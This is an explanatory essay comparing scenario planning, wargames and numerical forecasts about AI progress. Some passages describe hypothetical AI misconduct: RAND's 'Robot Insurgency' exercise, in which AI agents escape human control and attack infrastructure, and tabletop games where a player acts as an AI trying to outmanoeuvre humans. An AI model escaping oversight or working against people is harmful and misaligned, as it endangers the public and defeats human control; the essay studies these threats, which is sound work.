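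The Centre also consulted 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, and excluded people with direct ties to industry. Staff had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some experts thought a long, tense stand-off was also plausible, so the Arms Race scenario now includes both endings.

The paired endings show how much can depend on one event. In Plateau, a fictional company called FrontierAI starts a training run in early 2027 with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In one ending, the results are disappointing, AI shares crash, and people spend the next two years putting cheap, modest tools to good use. In the other, the run succeeds as investors hoped, but the world ends up worse off than in the first ending. A rival soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download, with safeguards against malicious changes. Outsiders break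 the safeguards in December 2027, and hackers then overwhelm small companies and local governments.

The Plateau scenario looks less likely than it did when the Centre finished work in April 2025. It has general-purpose agents still losing track during long tasks in 2026. But the Government Office for Science cites METR's finding that by February 2026 AI could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. Those tasks are more clearly defined than most office work, so the finding doesn't rule out a later plateau.

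### The case for using scenarios on AI risk

In 2024, Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, proposed AI Clarity, a programme to apply scenario planning to transformative AI. The group planned to collect scenarios and proposed strategies, then look for strategies that reduce existential risk across all the plausible scenarios. Like Karnofsky, it would give extra attention to scenarios in which transformative AI arrives early, which it took to mean within about ten years.

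It mainly argues that forecasting has not provided enough guidance. Experts give very different answers to the same question, and their answers change with its wording. Forecasters prefer to start from how often similar events have happened, but humanity has never been through a transition to transformative AI. In one tournament, AI experts and skilled generalist forecasters argued for months about the risk of extinction without converging.

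This shows that forecasts are weak, but not that scenarios do better. People who can't predict the future may also misjudge which uncertainties matter. Convergence Analysis accordingly recommends using scenarios alongside forecasts, partly because scenarios can show which questions are worth forecasting.

A stronger argument is that uncertainties interact. Convergence Analysis combines three possible dates for AGI with three levels of difficulty in making it safe, which gives nine scenarios. If safety is easy, AGI in five years might be better than AGI in 20, because people would get the benefits sooner, even though the later date may seem better when considered on its own. Delaying AGI could therefore help in some of the nine scenarios and do harm in others, which separate forecasts of the date and the difficulty wouldn't show.

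The group acknowledged that its research could do harm. A detailed scenario might show developers a faster route to advanced AI, or attract investors and intensify competition. The group proposed to publish general insights rather than technical details where necessary.

### Choosing by regret

Choosing a strategy is difficult when the scenarios have no probabilities. One method is to compare regrets. A strategy's regret in a scenario is the difference between its result and the best result that any available strategy would have achieved there. The planner picks the strategy whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

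Wack used a version of this in 1973. He was sure an oil shock was coming, but many managers wanted to keep building refineries and tankers. So his team added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the shock came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon. A new facility typically took 5 years to bring into service and 15 years to pay off.

For AI, suppose a government has three strategies and considers two worlds, one in which AI advances fast and one in which it advances slowly. The payoffs are invented:

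| Strategy | Payoff in fast world | Payoff in slow world | Regret in fast world | Regret in slow world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for fast | 10 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Prepare for slow | −10 | 8 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Hedge | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The hedge is preferred because its largest regret is only 4, although it isn't the best strategy in either world. The comparison doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely the fast world is, so it is useful when ministers disagree about the odds but can roughly agree on the payoffs.

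The best choice still depends on how likely each world is. If *p* is the chance of the fast world, the expected payoff is 2 + 8*p* from preparing for the fast world and 8 − 18*p* from preparing for the slow one, while the hedge's payoff is 6 in either world. The hedge therefore has the highest expected payoff only if *p* is between about 11% and 50%. A minister who puts the chance of rapid progress at 70% has a good reason to reject the hedge, because preparing for the fast world has an expected payoff of 7.6.

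### Objections and replies

A set of scenarios can leave out the issue that ends up mattering most. *Ghost in a Shell* reports that Shell's scenario archives barely mention the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels, and infers that planners didn't use scenarios to discuss atmospheric carbon dioxide until the late 1980s. The planners had thought hard about OPEC, governments and protesters, but largely neglected what would become the main long-term threat to an oil company's business.

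The Government Office for Science acknowledges a gap in its own scenarios. It generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, but it says that AI could become very capable without people using it widely, for instance because access is restricted. That possibility deserves a scenario, since the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute have warned that companies keep their strongest models in-house for months. Planners can reply that no small set can include everything and that they revise their sets, as the Office did after three years. The Office also asks departments to write more specific versions for their own areas, but a department that adds detail to the five existing scenarios may overlook possibilities that none of them covers.

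Another worry is that readers will treat the scenarios as equally likely. Two of the Office's five stories involve a slowdown in AI progress, two have it continue, and one has it take off. A reader who weights the stories equally gives a slowdown a 40% chance and a take-off 20%, although the Office did not choose those figures. Open Frontier's predecessor had AI progress continuing, and the Office changed this to a slowdown in the new set. That change moves 20 percentage points of such a reader's probability from continued progress to a slowdown.

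The Office considers likelihoods outside the scope of its work, and argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve uncertainty this deep. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods but chose not to, because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously and discuss the decisions that could lead to it. This concern has some merit, because officials who see "5%" beside a scenario may well skip it. But as Convergence Analysis points out, a strategy will probably work in some scenarios and fail in others, and then people have to decide which group is more likely. Rough probabilities would often be enough. In the example above, the government needs to know only whether the chance of the fast world is below 11%, above 50% or somewhere in between.

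Whether a strategy is "robust" also depends on which scenarios the planners kept. Suppose the government adds a third world, in which a war cuts off the foreign chips that its hedge relies on. In that world, preparing for fast progress yields 4, preparing for slow progress yields 5, and hedging yields −3. The hedge's largest regret doubles to 8, and preparing for fast progress, whose largest regret is still 6, becomes the best choice. The war may be very unlikely, but it counts as much as the other scenarios because the method ignores probability. Anyone who controls the list of scenarios can therefore influence which policy is chosen.

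This needn't involve bad faith. Barnett and colleagues quote the scholar Cynthia Selin's view that scenarios are "always selective and political", even when the people writing them try to be objective. The Office added Augmented Growth partly to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. That makes the set fairer to optimists, but a balanced set would mislead people if the real prospects were lopsided. Publishing the rejected combinations and the reasons for rejecting them, as the Centre partly does, at least lets critics add one back and test whether a policy still looks robust.

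Planners' most general reply is that these criticisms miss the purpose of scenarios. A 2013 article in Harvard Business Review says that Shell's scenario planning was never really about predicting the future. Wack wanted to change how managers pictured the world, so that they would notice events they would otherwise have dismissed. By that standard, a scenario can succeed even if nothing in it happens. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to combine elements of all its scenarios, which makes it hard for events to prove the set wrong.

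Wack did accept one test of scenarios, whether managers behaved differently afterwards. After finding that most of Shell's decision centres had carried on as before, he redesigned his scenarios around the assumptions that managers already held. The Office reports that departments across government have used its first set, but a department can hold a workshop on the five scenarios without changing its policy. To find out whether scenarios change people's judgement, researchers need to compare people who have used them with similar people who haven't, and some have run such experiments.

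## Role-play and tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, different people act for the different governments and companies, and their goals usually conflict. A scenario writer decides what every party does, so it is easy to have them do whatever the plot needs. For example, a writer can have China sign a treaty, but an American player who wants one has to persuade the person playing China, who may prefer to steal her AI model.

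Some evidence suggests that role-play improves predictions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both did very badly when they only imagined themselves in each side's place, but groups that took on the roles and interacted did much better. However, a game about AI also depends on someone's guess about what the technology will be able to do, and role-play doesn't improve that guess.

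### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is probably the best-documented game about the future of AI. Shahar Avin, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, first tried a role-play on AI strategy with two Oxford researchers in July 2017, and the game took shape in 2018. At first it had almost no rules. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and a facilitator decided what happened. The story in one game ended in 2035 with 17% unemployment, a universal basic income and a Chinese city about to open on Mars. Sources in the story were between 25% and 75% confident that the first AGI was safe.

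The designers wanted realistic moves, including some less obvious ones. As a rule of thumb, players were supposed to make one action in ten something they thought only 10% likely. Lifland suspected that *AI 2027* was too calm, and this rule is a sensible remedy.

Free-form games are hard to compare, so in 2019 the designers wrote firmer rules. Eight players formed four teams: the American government, the Chinese government, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent. Each government had a president and a defence chief, and each company had a chief executive and a head of its AI lab. A turn, which represents two years in the version played since 2020, goes roughly like this:

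1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses up to two "policy actions", which could be anything from a visa scheme to a naval blockade, and divides its research capacity among AI projects. It doesn't know what the others have chosen, and it can keep its own choices secret.
3. The facilitator settles all the actions at once, using judgement, dice, and each team's budget and scores for "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power.

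Research follows a "technology tree", in which simpler technologies unlock more advanced ones. The top technology is what the designers call "radically transformative AI", which is close to what Karnofsky calls transformative AI. New products also create problems that reduce "global stability" if nobody deals with them.

A team that launches radically transformative AI usually has to roll dice to determine whether the system is safe. When several teams launch, each rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 70% with one launch and 34% with three.

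### Patterns in 43 games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The three facilitators were meant to complete a form about the main events after each game, but they did so for only 17. For the study, each facilitator separately listed what had stood out, using the forms as a reminder. A fourth researcher, who had not run any of the games, then led a session in which the facilitators grouped their answers into 12 clusters.

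Racing was among the most consistent patterns. When research was public, the technology companies almost always competed to advance as fast as they could. They told governments that safety mattered but often put off their own safety work until the end. No team delayed launching radically transformative AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

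The US and China often began serious negotiations only near the end of the game, when they had too little time to agree on terms. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one would not. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to prevent a launch.

Early choices limited what players could do later, though players seldom seemed to notice this at the time. A team that neglected security might lead for most of the game and then discover that a rival had stolen its research. Some governments acted firmly on AI safety at first and then moved on to other matters. The best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns, and agreed on rigorous ways to check compliance.

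The study gives few counts, mostly reporting that patterns happened "often" or "in quite a few games". Forms were available for only 40% of the games, so much depended on memory, and dramatic endings are easier to remember than dull ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators also designed the game, co-wrote the paper and regularly compared notes, so their impressions are not independent. The players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. The game concentrates on big companies, although start-ups produced many of the best AI systems of the period.

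The findings about China show how much the choice of players can matter. Players portrayed the Chinese government as steadier than the American one and at least as careful about safety. Over the years, the facilitators became more willing to accept China "winning" the race if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. But many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones, so their portrayals are better evidence of how they imagine the Chinese government than of how it would behave.

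### Playing the AI

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, which its team used while writing *AI 2027*, one player acts as the AI systems. Ω Labs' *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an invitation to a session at a community space, lists the other roles as the US government, China, the press and public, and a leading AI company's management and safety team. Because the safety team has its own player, the company's leaders can't assume their staff will go along with them. The facilitator plays "Reality", which covers the rest of the world, and rolls dice when the result of a contested action is uncertain. Each turn takes about half an hour and represents one to three months.

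In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the role of an AI. He began by rolling some dice, and in each round the AI he played became more capable, including at training even more powerful systems. He points out that he isn't a superintelligence, so a real one could probably make better plans than he could.

If the humans defeat the AI in an exercise, they may have won only because a human was playing it. A win for the AI is more informative, because a superintelligence could presumably find any winning plan that a human player found. Even then, the facilitator has to judge correctly whether the plan would work. One participant, commenting on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, wished that players' creative strategies got an accurate response instead of whatever the game master had time to improvise. The same participant thought they had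 learned about as much from a similar game that lasted an hour and a half as from playing the AI Futures game for more than six hours.

The AI Futures Project values tabletop exercises partly because each player pursues the interests of their role, so the resulting story is roughly in equilibrium. If a writer has overlooked a reason for China to steal a model, the person playing China will probably point it out. But the team still had to decide which of the players' ideas belonged in *AI 2027*.

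### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND's exercises are much shorter. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, without preparing, and act as senior members of the US National Security Council. They discuss a crisis and advise the president on how to respond. RAND expects American policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to crises, so it wants to find out beforehand what the government would lack. Girven, writing about the project, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number in the hundreds.

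*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario in which a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots and critical infrastructure across the US. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that have escaped human control and are spreading around the world.

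The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted a forceful response that would deter it from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down computer networks. The US could hardly do both, so the players looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also realised they didn't know which machines the government could shut down, or how it would get the companies that make and run them to cooperate.

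It was predictable that the response would depend on the culprit. The question about shutdowns is more useful, because officials can now check whether anyone has the power to order one. Only 17 of the 50 places went to current or former officials, and analysts filled 11 of the 12 places in one run, but that matters less when the aim is to find questions officials can check.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a second scenario, in which China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached it already and asks for the government's support. Players who were mainly afraid of falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or hold China back. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding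 with China. The players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. A real committee could easily have the same argument without noticing that its members meant different things by AGI.

These exercises lack one of the main advantages of a game, because all the players are on the same side. RAND writes both turns in advance, so China and the rogue AI do whatever the script requires. RAND's notetakers also look for capabilities and plans that the government needs, so they are likely to find some every time. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better biological surveillance, early warning and intelligence among the proposed capabilities. These may all be useful, but the exercises can't show whether they are worth the money.

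RAND has since recruited players closer to government decision-making. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

### The world or the rules?

A single game can reveal an overlooked move or a gap in authority, even if the players weren't typical, because people can check the finding afterwards. For example, if nobody at the table knows who may order a data centre to shut down, a lawyer can look it up.

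Frequencies are much harder to learn from games. If something happens in all four runs of an exercise, its true rate could be as low as 47%, even if the runs were a random sample, since an event with that probability would happen in all four runs about 5% of the time. If it happened in all 43 games of Intelligence Rising, the true rate could be as low as 93% by the same standard. But this would still be the rate in games with the same rules and similar players, and playing more of them can't remove a bias they all share.

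Some of the patterns in Intelligence Rising are clearly due largely to its rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted first, so it is not surprising that governments usually struggled to keep up. A government also has to use one of its two policy actions to regulate, while a company can do research without using any.

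The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they really expected, partly so that the political setting would still be familiar by the end. By 2024 they thought the faster pace had been surprisingly accurate. This counts in favour of the assumption they wrote into the rules, but the games themselves provided no evidence for it.

Teams' refusal to delay a launch is harder to attribute to the rules, since facilitators offered them the option and many players already knew about AI safety. But teams may have refused because they had victory conditions to meet, or because nobody in the room would suffer if the launch went wrong. To find out which matters, designers could change the victory conditions and see whether more teams wait.

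In 2023, the designers added a "policy tree", based on research into how governments could regulate the most advanced AI. In earlier games, government players had often struggled to think of effective policies. Games with the tree could have helped to show whether these players fell behind the companies partly because they had to invent policies on the spot. The study excludes those games, which makes the other 43 easier to compare but leaves that question untested.

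To learn from comparing how players behave in different versions of an exercise, designers have to change one thing at a time. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* describes running the AI Futures exercise once unchanged, then with a new scenario about animal welfare, and later with further modifications. This is a good way to develop a new game, but if players behaved differently between runs, it would be hard to say why.

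A better test would assign the rules at random. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising came to believe that the losing side attacks partly because it fears for its survival, and that guaranteeing each state's autonomy would help. Suppose 40 groups play, and a random half start with such a guarantee. If the losing side attacks in 12 of the 20 games without the guarantee and 4 of the 20 with it, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the guarantee had no effect. The designers could then repeat the test with slower AI progress, or with a launch that gives the winner less power. If the guarantee still helped, the result would depend less on their assumptions about AI.

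This would take too much time with a long game, as the 43 games took almost 200 hours over four years. RAND's two-hour exercises would suit it better. RAND already repeats each scenario with different groups and plans to look for trends once it has enough runs. However, it made small changes between the four runs of Robot Insurgency to sharpen the discussion. It could instead tell half the groups in the first turn that the evidence points to China, and see how many of them still want China's help when they learn about the rogue AI.

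## Numerical models and expert forecasts

The rules of Intelligence Rising include its designers' guess about how fast AI would advance. Scenario writers make the same guess, often without stating it. In a numerical model, the author has to state the guess as a number, which other people can change to see how the result changes. One or two numbers that nobody can measure, such as recalcitrance in Bostrom's growth relation, usually determine the result, while many of the others matter little.

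### Brains and feedback loops

Ajeya Cotra published the "biological anchors" model in 2020. It estimates how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain, then projects when someone could afford it. The inputs are the brain's computing capacity, the price of hardware, spending, and the efficiency of algorithms. Sarma and colleagues report that the model's median date for transformative AI was around 2050, with a substantial chance of arrival in the 2030s or 2040s.

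The forecast is most sensitive to the brain's capacity, for which estimates differ by orders of magnitude depending on what one counts. The computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold a year, a requirement a thousand times larger than expected would delay the predicted date by only 4.3 years. But spending can't increase that fast forever, and if computation doubled only every two years, the delay would be 20 years.

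The model also assumes that brain-sized computation is enough for AGI. Karnofsky defended the model as a way to bound the date of AGI rather than pinpoint it, which is a more reasonable use. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Cotra had assumed, and by 2022 she had moved her forecast earlier.

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model added a feedback loop, in which AI automates some research tasks, this speeds up research, and faster research produces AI that can automate more tasks. The model uses hardware costs, gains in training efficiency, and the rate at which AI can replace human researchers. Under many assumptions, AI in the model goes from slightly speeding up research to being able to fully replace researchers in a few years rather than decades.

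The result of a takeoff model depends mainly on how quickly AI automates research and whether some tasks always need people. In a simplified case, AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, so research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. That is twice as fast when *f* is 50%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Modellers can therefore expect very different takeoffs even if they disagree only about how much of the last tenth of the work AI can automate.

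### From 16 hours to a working year

Newer numerical models start from measurements of what AI can do. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. In spring 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate.

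A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, which is almost exactly seven doublings. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, puts the more recent figure at roughly four months. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested the model, gives these dates:

| Time per doubling | Months needed | One-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
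| 7 months | 49 | April 2030 |
| 4 months | 28 | July 2028 |
| 4 months at first, then 10% less each time | 21 | December 2027 |

The calculation starts at the limit of what METR can reliably measure. METR (2026) warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it would need longer tasks to confirm even the first doubling.

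A 50% success rate is also low for an employee. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour at a 50% success rate but about 15 minutes at 80%. If that ratio still holds, a one-year horizon at 80% needs two more doublings than one at 50%, which would add 8 months at the faster constant rate or 14 at the slower one.

Even a system with a one-year horizon might not be able to do a year of someone's work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, whereas a programmer often has to find out what the customer wants. The people METR timed were also new to the tasks, and an employee who knew the code would have finished sooner. In a trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster.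 Today's tools are much better, but the trial is a good reason not to infer productivity from test scores or users' impressions.

Forecasters can allow for this gap by requiring a longer horizon. In the timelines forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland required a horizon of ten years for a "superhuman coder", while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic required a month and a half. The horizon would have to double 6.3 times to get from the shorter threshold to the longer one, which would take about two years if it doubled every four months and more than three and a half years if it doubled every seven.

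### titotal's critique

Lifland and Jurkovic gave a probability of roughly 40% to a curve like the one in the table's last row, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal worked through their code. As titotal (2025) shows in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the horizon on this curve is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀(1 − *αt*/*T*₀)^(ln 2/ln(1 − *α*))

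Here *H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *T*₀ is the first doubling time and *α* is the fractional reduction in doubling time per doubling. With *T*₀ = 4.5 months and *α* = 0.1, the bracket reaches zero after 45 months and the horizon becomes infinite. The time this takes doesn't depend on *H*₀. When a Reddit user replaced the starting horizon of 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, the full simulation's most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although its median moved to 2035.

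A model that produces an infinity can still be useful if it is applied only to a short period. The more serious problem was that the date depended so heavily on the 10% figure. The paper gave little reason for choosing that figure and kept it fixed in its simulations.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic himself put the speed-up from AI tools at 3–30%. The authors' preferred method appeared to rely on a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but the code never used that curve. The forecasters had entered their own dates instead.

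Past time horizons can't show which curve is right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to only 11 data points almost equally well, yet by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six different stories about the same data led to forecasts of superhuman coders within a year, within ten years, or never.

Lifland first replied that the critique would not significantly move the team's median, then conceded that it might. The team paid titotal $500 and later answered at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. One bug that titotal found had changed the forecast by nine months. After the team also addressed problems found by another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few improvements of its own, Lifland's median in the simpler of the two models moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the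 end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The team still defends acceleration, and now thinks it deserved more weight. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so if progress reaches that point, the horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially. Longer tasks also require repeated use of the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so extending the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 may be easier than extending it from one minute to two. These arguments make some acceleration plausible, but they don't establish when it would start or why each doubling should take 10% less time.

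titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on such models and should look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answers that some decisions require a guess about timelines anyway. Someone who spends three years at law school and ignores AI is implicitly betting that AGI is far away. He is right about that, but a student can make the decision with a rough range of dates. The original model couldn't justify anything more precise, and its simulations and charts made it look as though it could.

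### The AI Futures Model

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its old model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it assumes that AI will speed up research less before that point.

Its main inputs are time horizons, growth in computing power, AI's skill at research, and the rate at which research gets harder. It has three stages:

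1. **AI automates coding.** The milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The modellers choose the time horizon they think this requires, then estimate how much computing power and software efficiency it would take to get there.
2. **AI takes over "research taste",** the skill of choosing which experiments to run. AI replaces the weakest researchers first, so the company gains little until AI is better than most of them.
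3. **AI improves itself,** up to and beyond superintelligence.

If *S* is the efficiency of AI software and *E* is research effort (taste multiplied by the rate of experiments), the model has

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − *β*) × *E*

where *β* measures how much harder research gets as software improves. Suppose that each doubling of *S* multiplies research effort by 2^*a*. Then each doubling takes 2^(*β* − *a*) times as long as the last. With *β* = 1 and *a* = 0.5, each takes 41% longer and progress slows. With *a* = 1.5, each takes 29% less time and progress explodes.

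The date of the Automated Coder therefore depends heavily on the horizon it requires, and in this simplified version the speed of takeoff depends on whether *a* is greater than *β*. Both are hard to measure in advance. Once coding is fast, computing power for experiments may also become the main constraint, although a company could relieve it for a while by moving chips from serving customers to research.

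In April 2026, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. The reasons included a new version of METR's measurements and data from newly tested models. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the dates slightly earlier again. It also added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up work. These additions make the forecast less dependent on time horizons, which is sensible now that METR is having trouble measuring them.

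### Forecasts in 2026

Other forecasters expect AGI much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. In July, about 1,800 to 1,900 people were answering each of the two main questions on general AI on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts.

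| Forecaster | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, April | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| AI experts, spring | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

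The forecast dates differ partly because the forecasts define their milestones differently. An Automated Coder has to replace one occupation, at a company with more AI expertise than almost any other, while the Institute's AGI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus needs criteria that someone can check, which Sarma and colleagues think tends to produce an easier target and an earlier date.

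The Institute's dates also apply only if AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree it exists before 2100. Together, the two answers suggest only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts as much as its substance. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues note that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, but deployment alone seems unlikely to explain a 69-year gap, and they treat the gap as evidence that framing affects answers.

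Different definitions don't account for all the differences between forecasts. The superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, but it has the earlier date in the table because the AI Futures team changed its mind between April and November. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

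### Three cruxes

Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to three "cruxes", questions whose answers largely determine a person's forecast.

The main disagreement about capabilities is whether more computing power and data, with modest improvements to current methods, will be enough for AGI. Optimists point out that performance has improved predictably with scale over many orders of magnitude. Sceptics reply that current systems lack reliable models of the world, and some add that these systems may be unable to invent whatever would replace them. High-quality public text may also run out between 2026 and 2032. The most informative evidence would come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, particularly from whether the resulting models do better on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

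The diffusion crux is how fast capable AI would change the economy. Regulation, liability, slow-moving organisations and the need for physical equipment could all slow this change. Current productivity figures can't show whether very capable AI would overcome these obstacles.

The takeoff crux is how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level. Some expect steady progress that outsiders can observe, and others expect sudden, very rapid progress inside a company. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to hold back progress for a decade or more, even after AI fully automates research. The share of AI research done by AI would be useful evidence, but AI companies hold most of the data. A rising share might also mean only that companies need more automation to maintain their existing pace.

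### Which signals to trust

Sarma and colleagues also rate the signals that people use to judge timelines:

- **High robustness:** trends in computing power, capital investment, and the shift of forecasts towards earlier dates.
- **Medium:** the continued improvement of models with scale.
- **Low:** specific dates, and forecasts of economic effects.

The ratings measure consistency and independence, not accuracy about any particular date. Even on those criteria, two of the high ratings seem too high. The companies that invest most are often those that predict AGI soonest, so their spending does little to confirm their predictions. Forecasters also read one another and respond to the same new models, so a simultaneous shift in their forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge both problems elsewhere in their review.

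Their finding about validation is more convincing. Competing groups have refined and tested weather and economic models for decades. A single person or small team typically builds an influential AI forecasting model, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. The *AI 2027* timelines code had only about 300 lines, yet the nine-month bug went unnoticed until a volunteer found it in their spare time. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, some key parameters in Davidson's model seem to have been so far off that correcting them moves its median for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030.

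Sarma and colleagues recommend paying independent teams to look for flaws in such models. Their reviews would catch errors of this kind before a forecast influences policy, but they wouldn't reveal when AGI will arrive.

### Using forecasts with scenarios

A minister can't tell from a forecast of when AI will automate research whether a treaty would delay it. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional questions, in which forecasters estimate how likely an outcome is if somebody takes a particular action. For example, forecasters might give a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, but 20% if there is a verified treaty and 70% if there isn't. These figures are consistent if the treaty has a 20% chance. A scenario such as Plan A can supply the details of the treaty, so that everyone is forecasting the same thing.

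Conditional forecasts still need careful interpretation, because a condition can be a sign of how AI is progressing as well as an influence on it. For example, governments may sign a treaty only if AI is advancing alarmingly fast. Forecasters could then give superhuman AI a higher chance with a treaty than without one, even if they think the treaty would slow it down. It helps to ask them to compare two worlds that are identical until the day a treaty is signed in one of them.

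Forecasts can also show which events would help tell scenarios apart. For example, wages could distinguish two of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. Suppose forecasters give a 15% chance that office workers' real wages will fall by 2028 under Augmented Growth and a 60% chance under Transformation Economy. If wages fall, an official who had considered these two scenarios equally likely and ruled out the others should give Transformation Economy an 80% chance.

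Sarma and colleagues suggest signs to watch for on each crux, including performance on problems unlike the training data, productivity statistics, and the share of AI research that AI does. They think people who expect AGI to be decades away should reconsider their assumptions if that share passes 50%, or if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. But they advise against tying automatic responses to such thresholds. AI has already passed professional examinations and many tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years, and no single milestone changed policy much.

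## Experiments on how scenarios change people's judgement

Someone who has just read a vivid scenario such as *AI 2027* may give different probabilities for future events than someone who hasn't. Psychologists have measured such effects since the 1970s, mostly on topics other than AI. Their results seem to conflict, largely because some experiments measure how likely people think one story is, while others measure how wide a range of outcomes people consider possible.

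### Poland and the broken embassy ties

In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul and published the results in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Most of the participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

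These estimates can't both be right. Imagine 10,000 ways in which 1983 could go, with relations suspended in 14 of them. An invasion followed by a suspension can happen in at most those 14, but the second group's estimate amounts to 47. In symbols,

P(invasion and suspension) = P(suspension) × P(invasion, given suspension)

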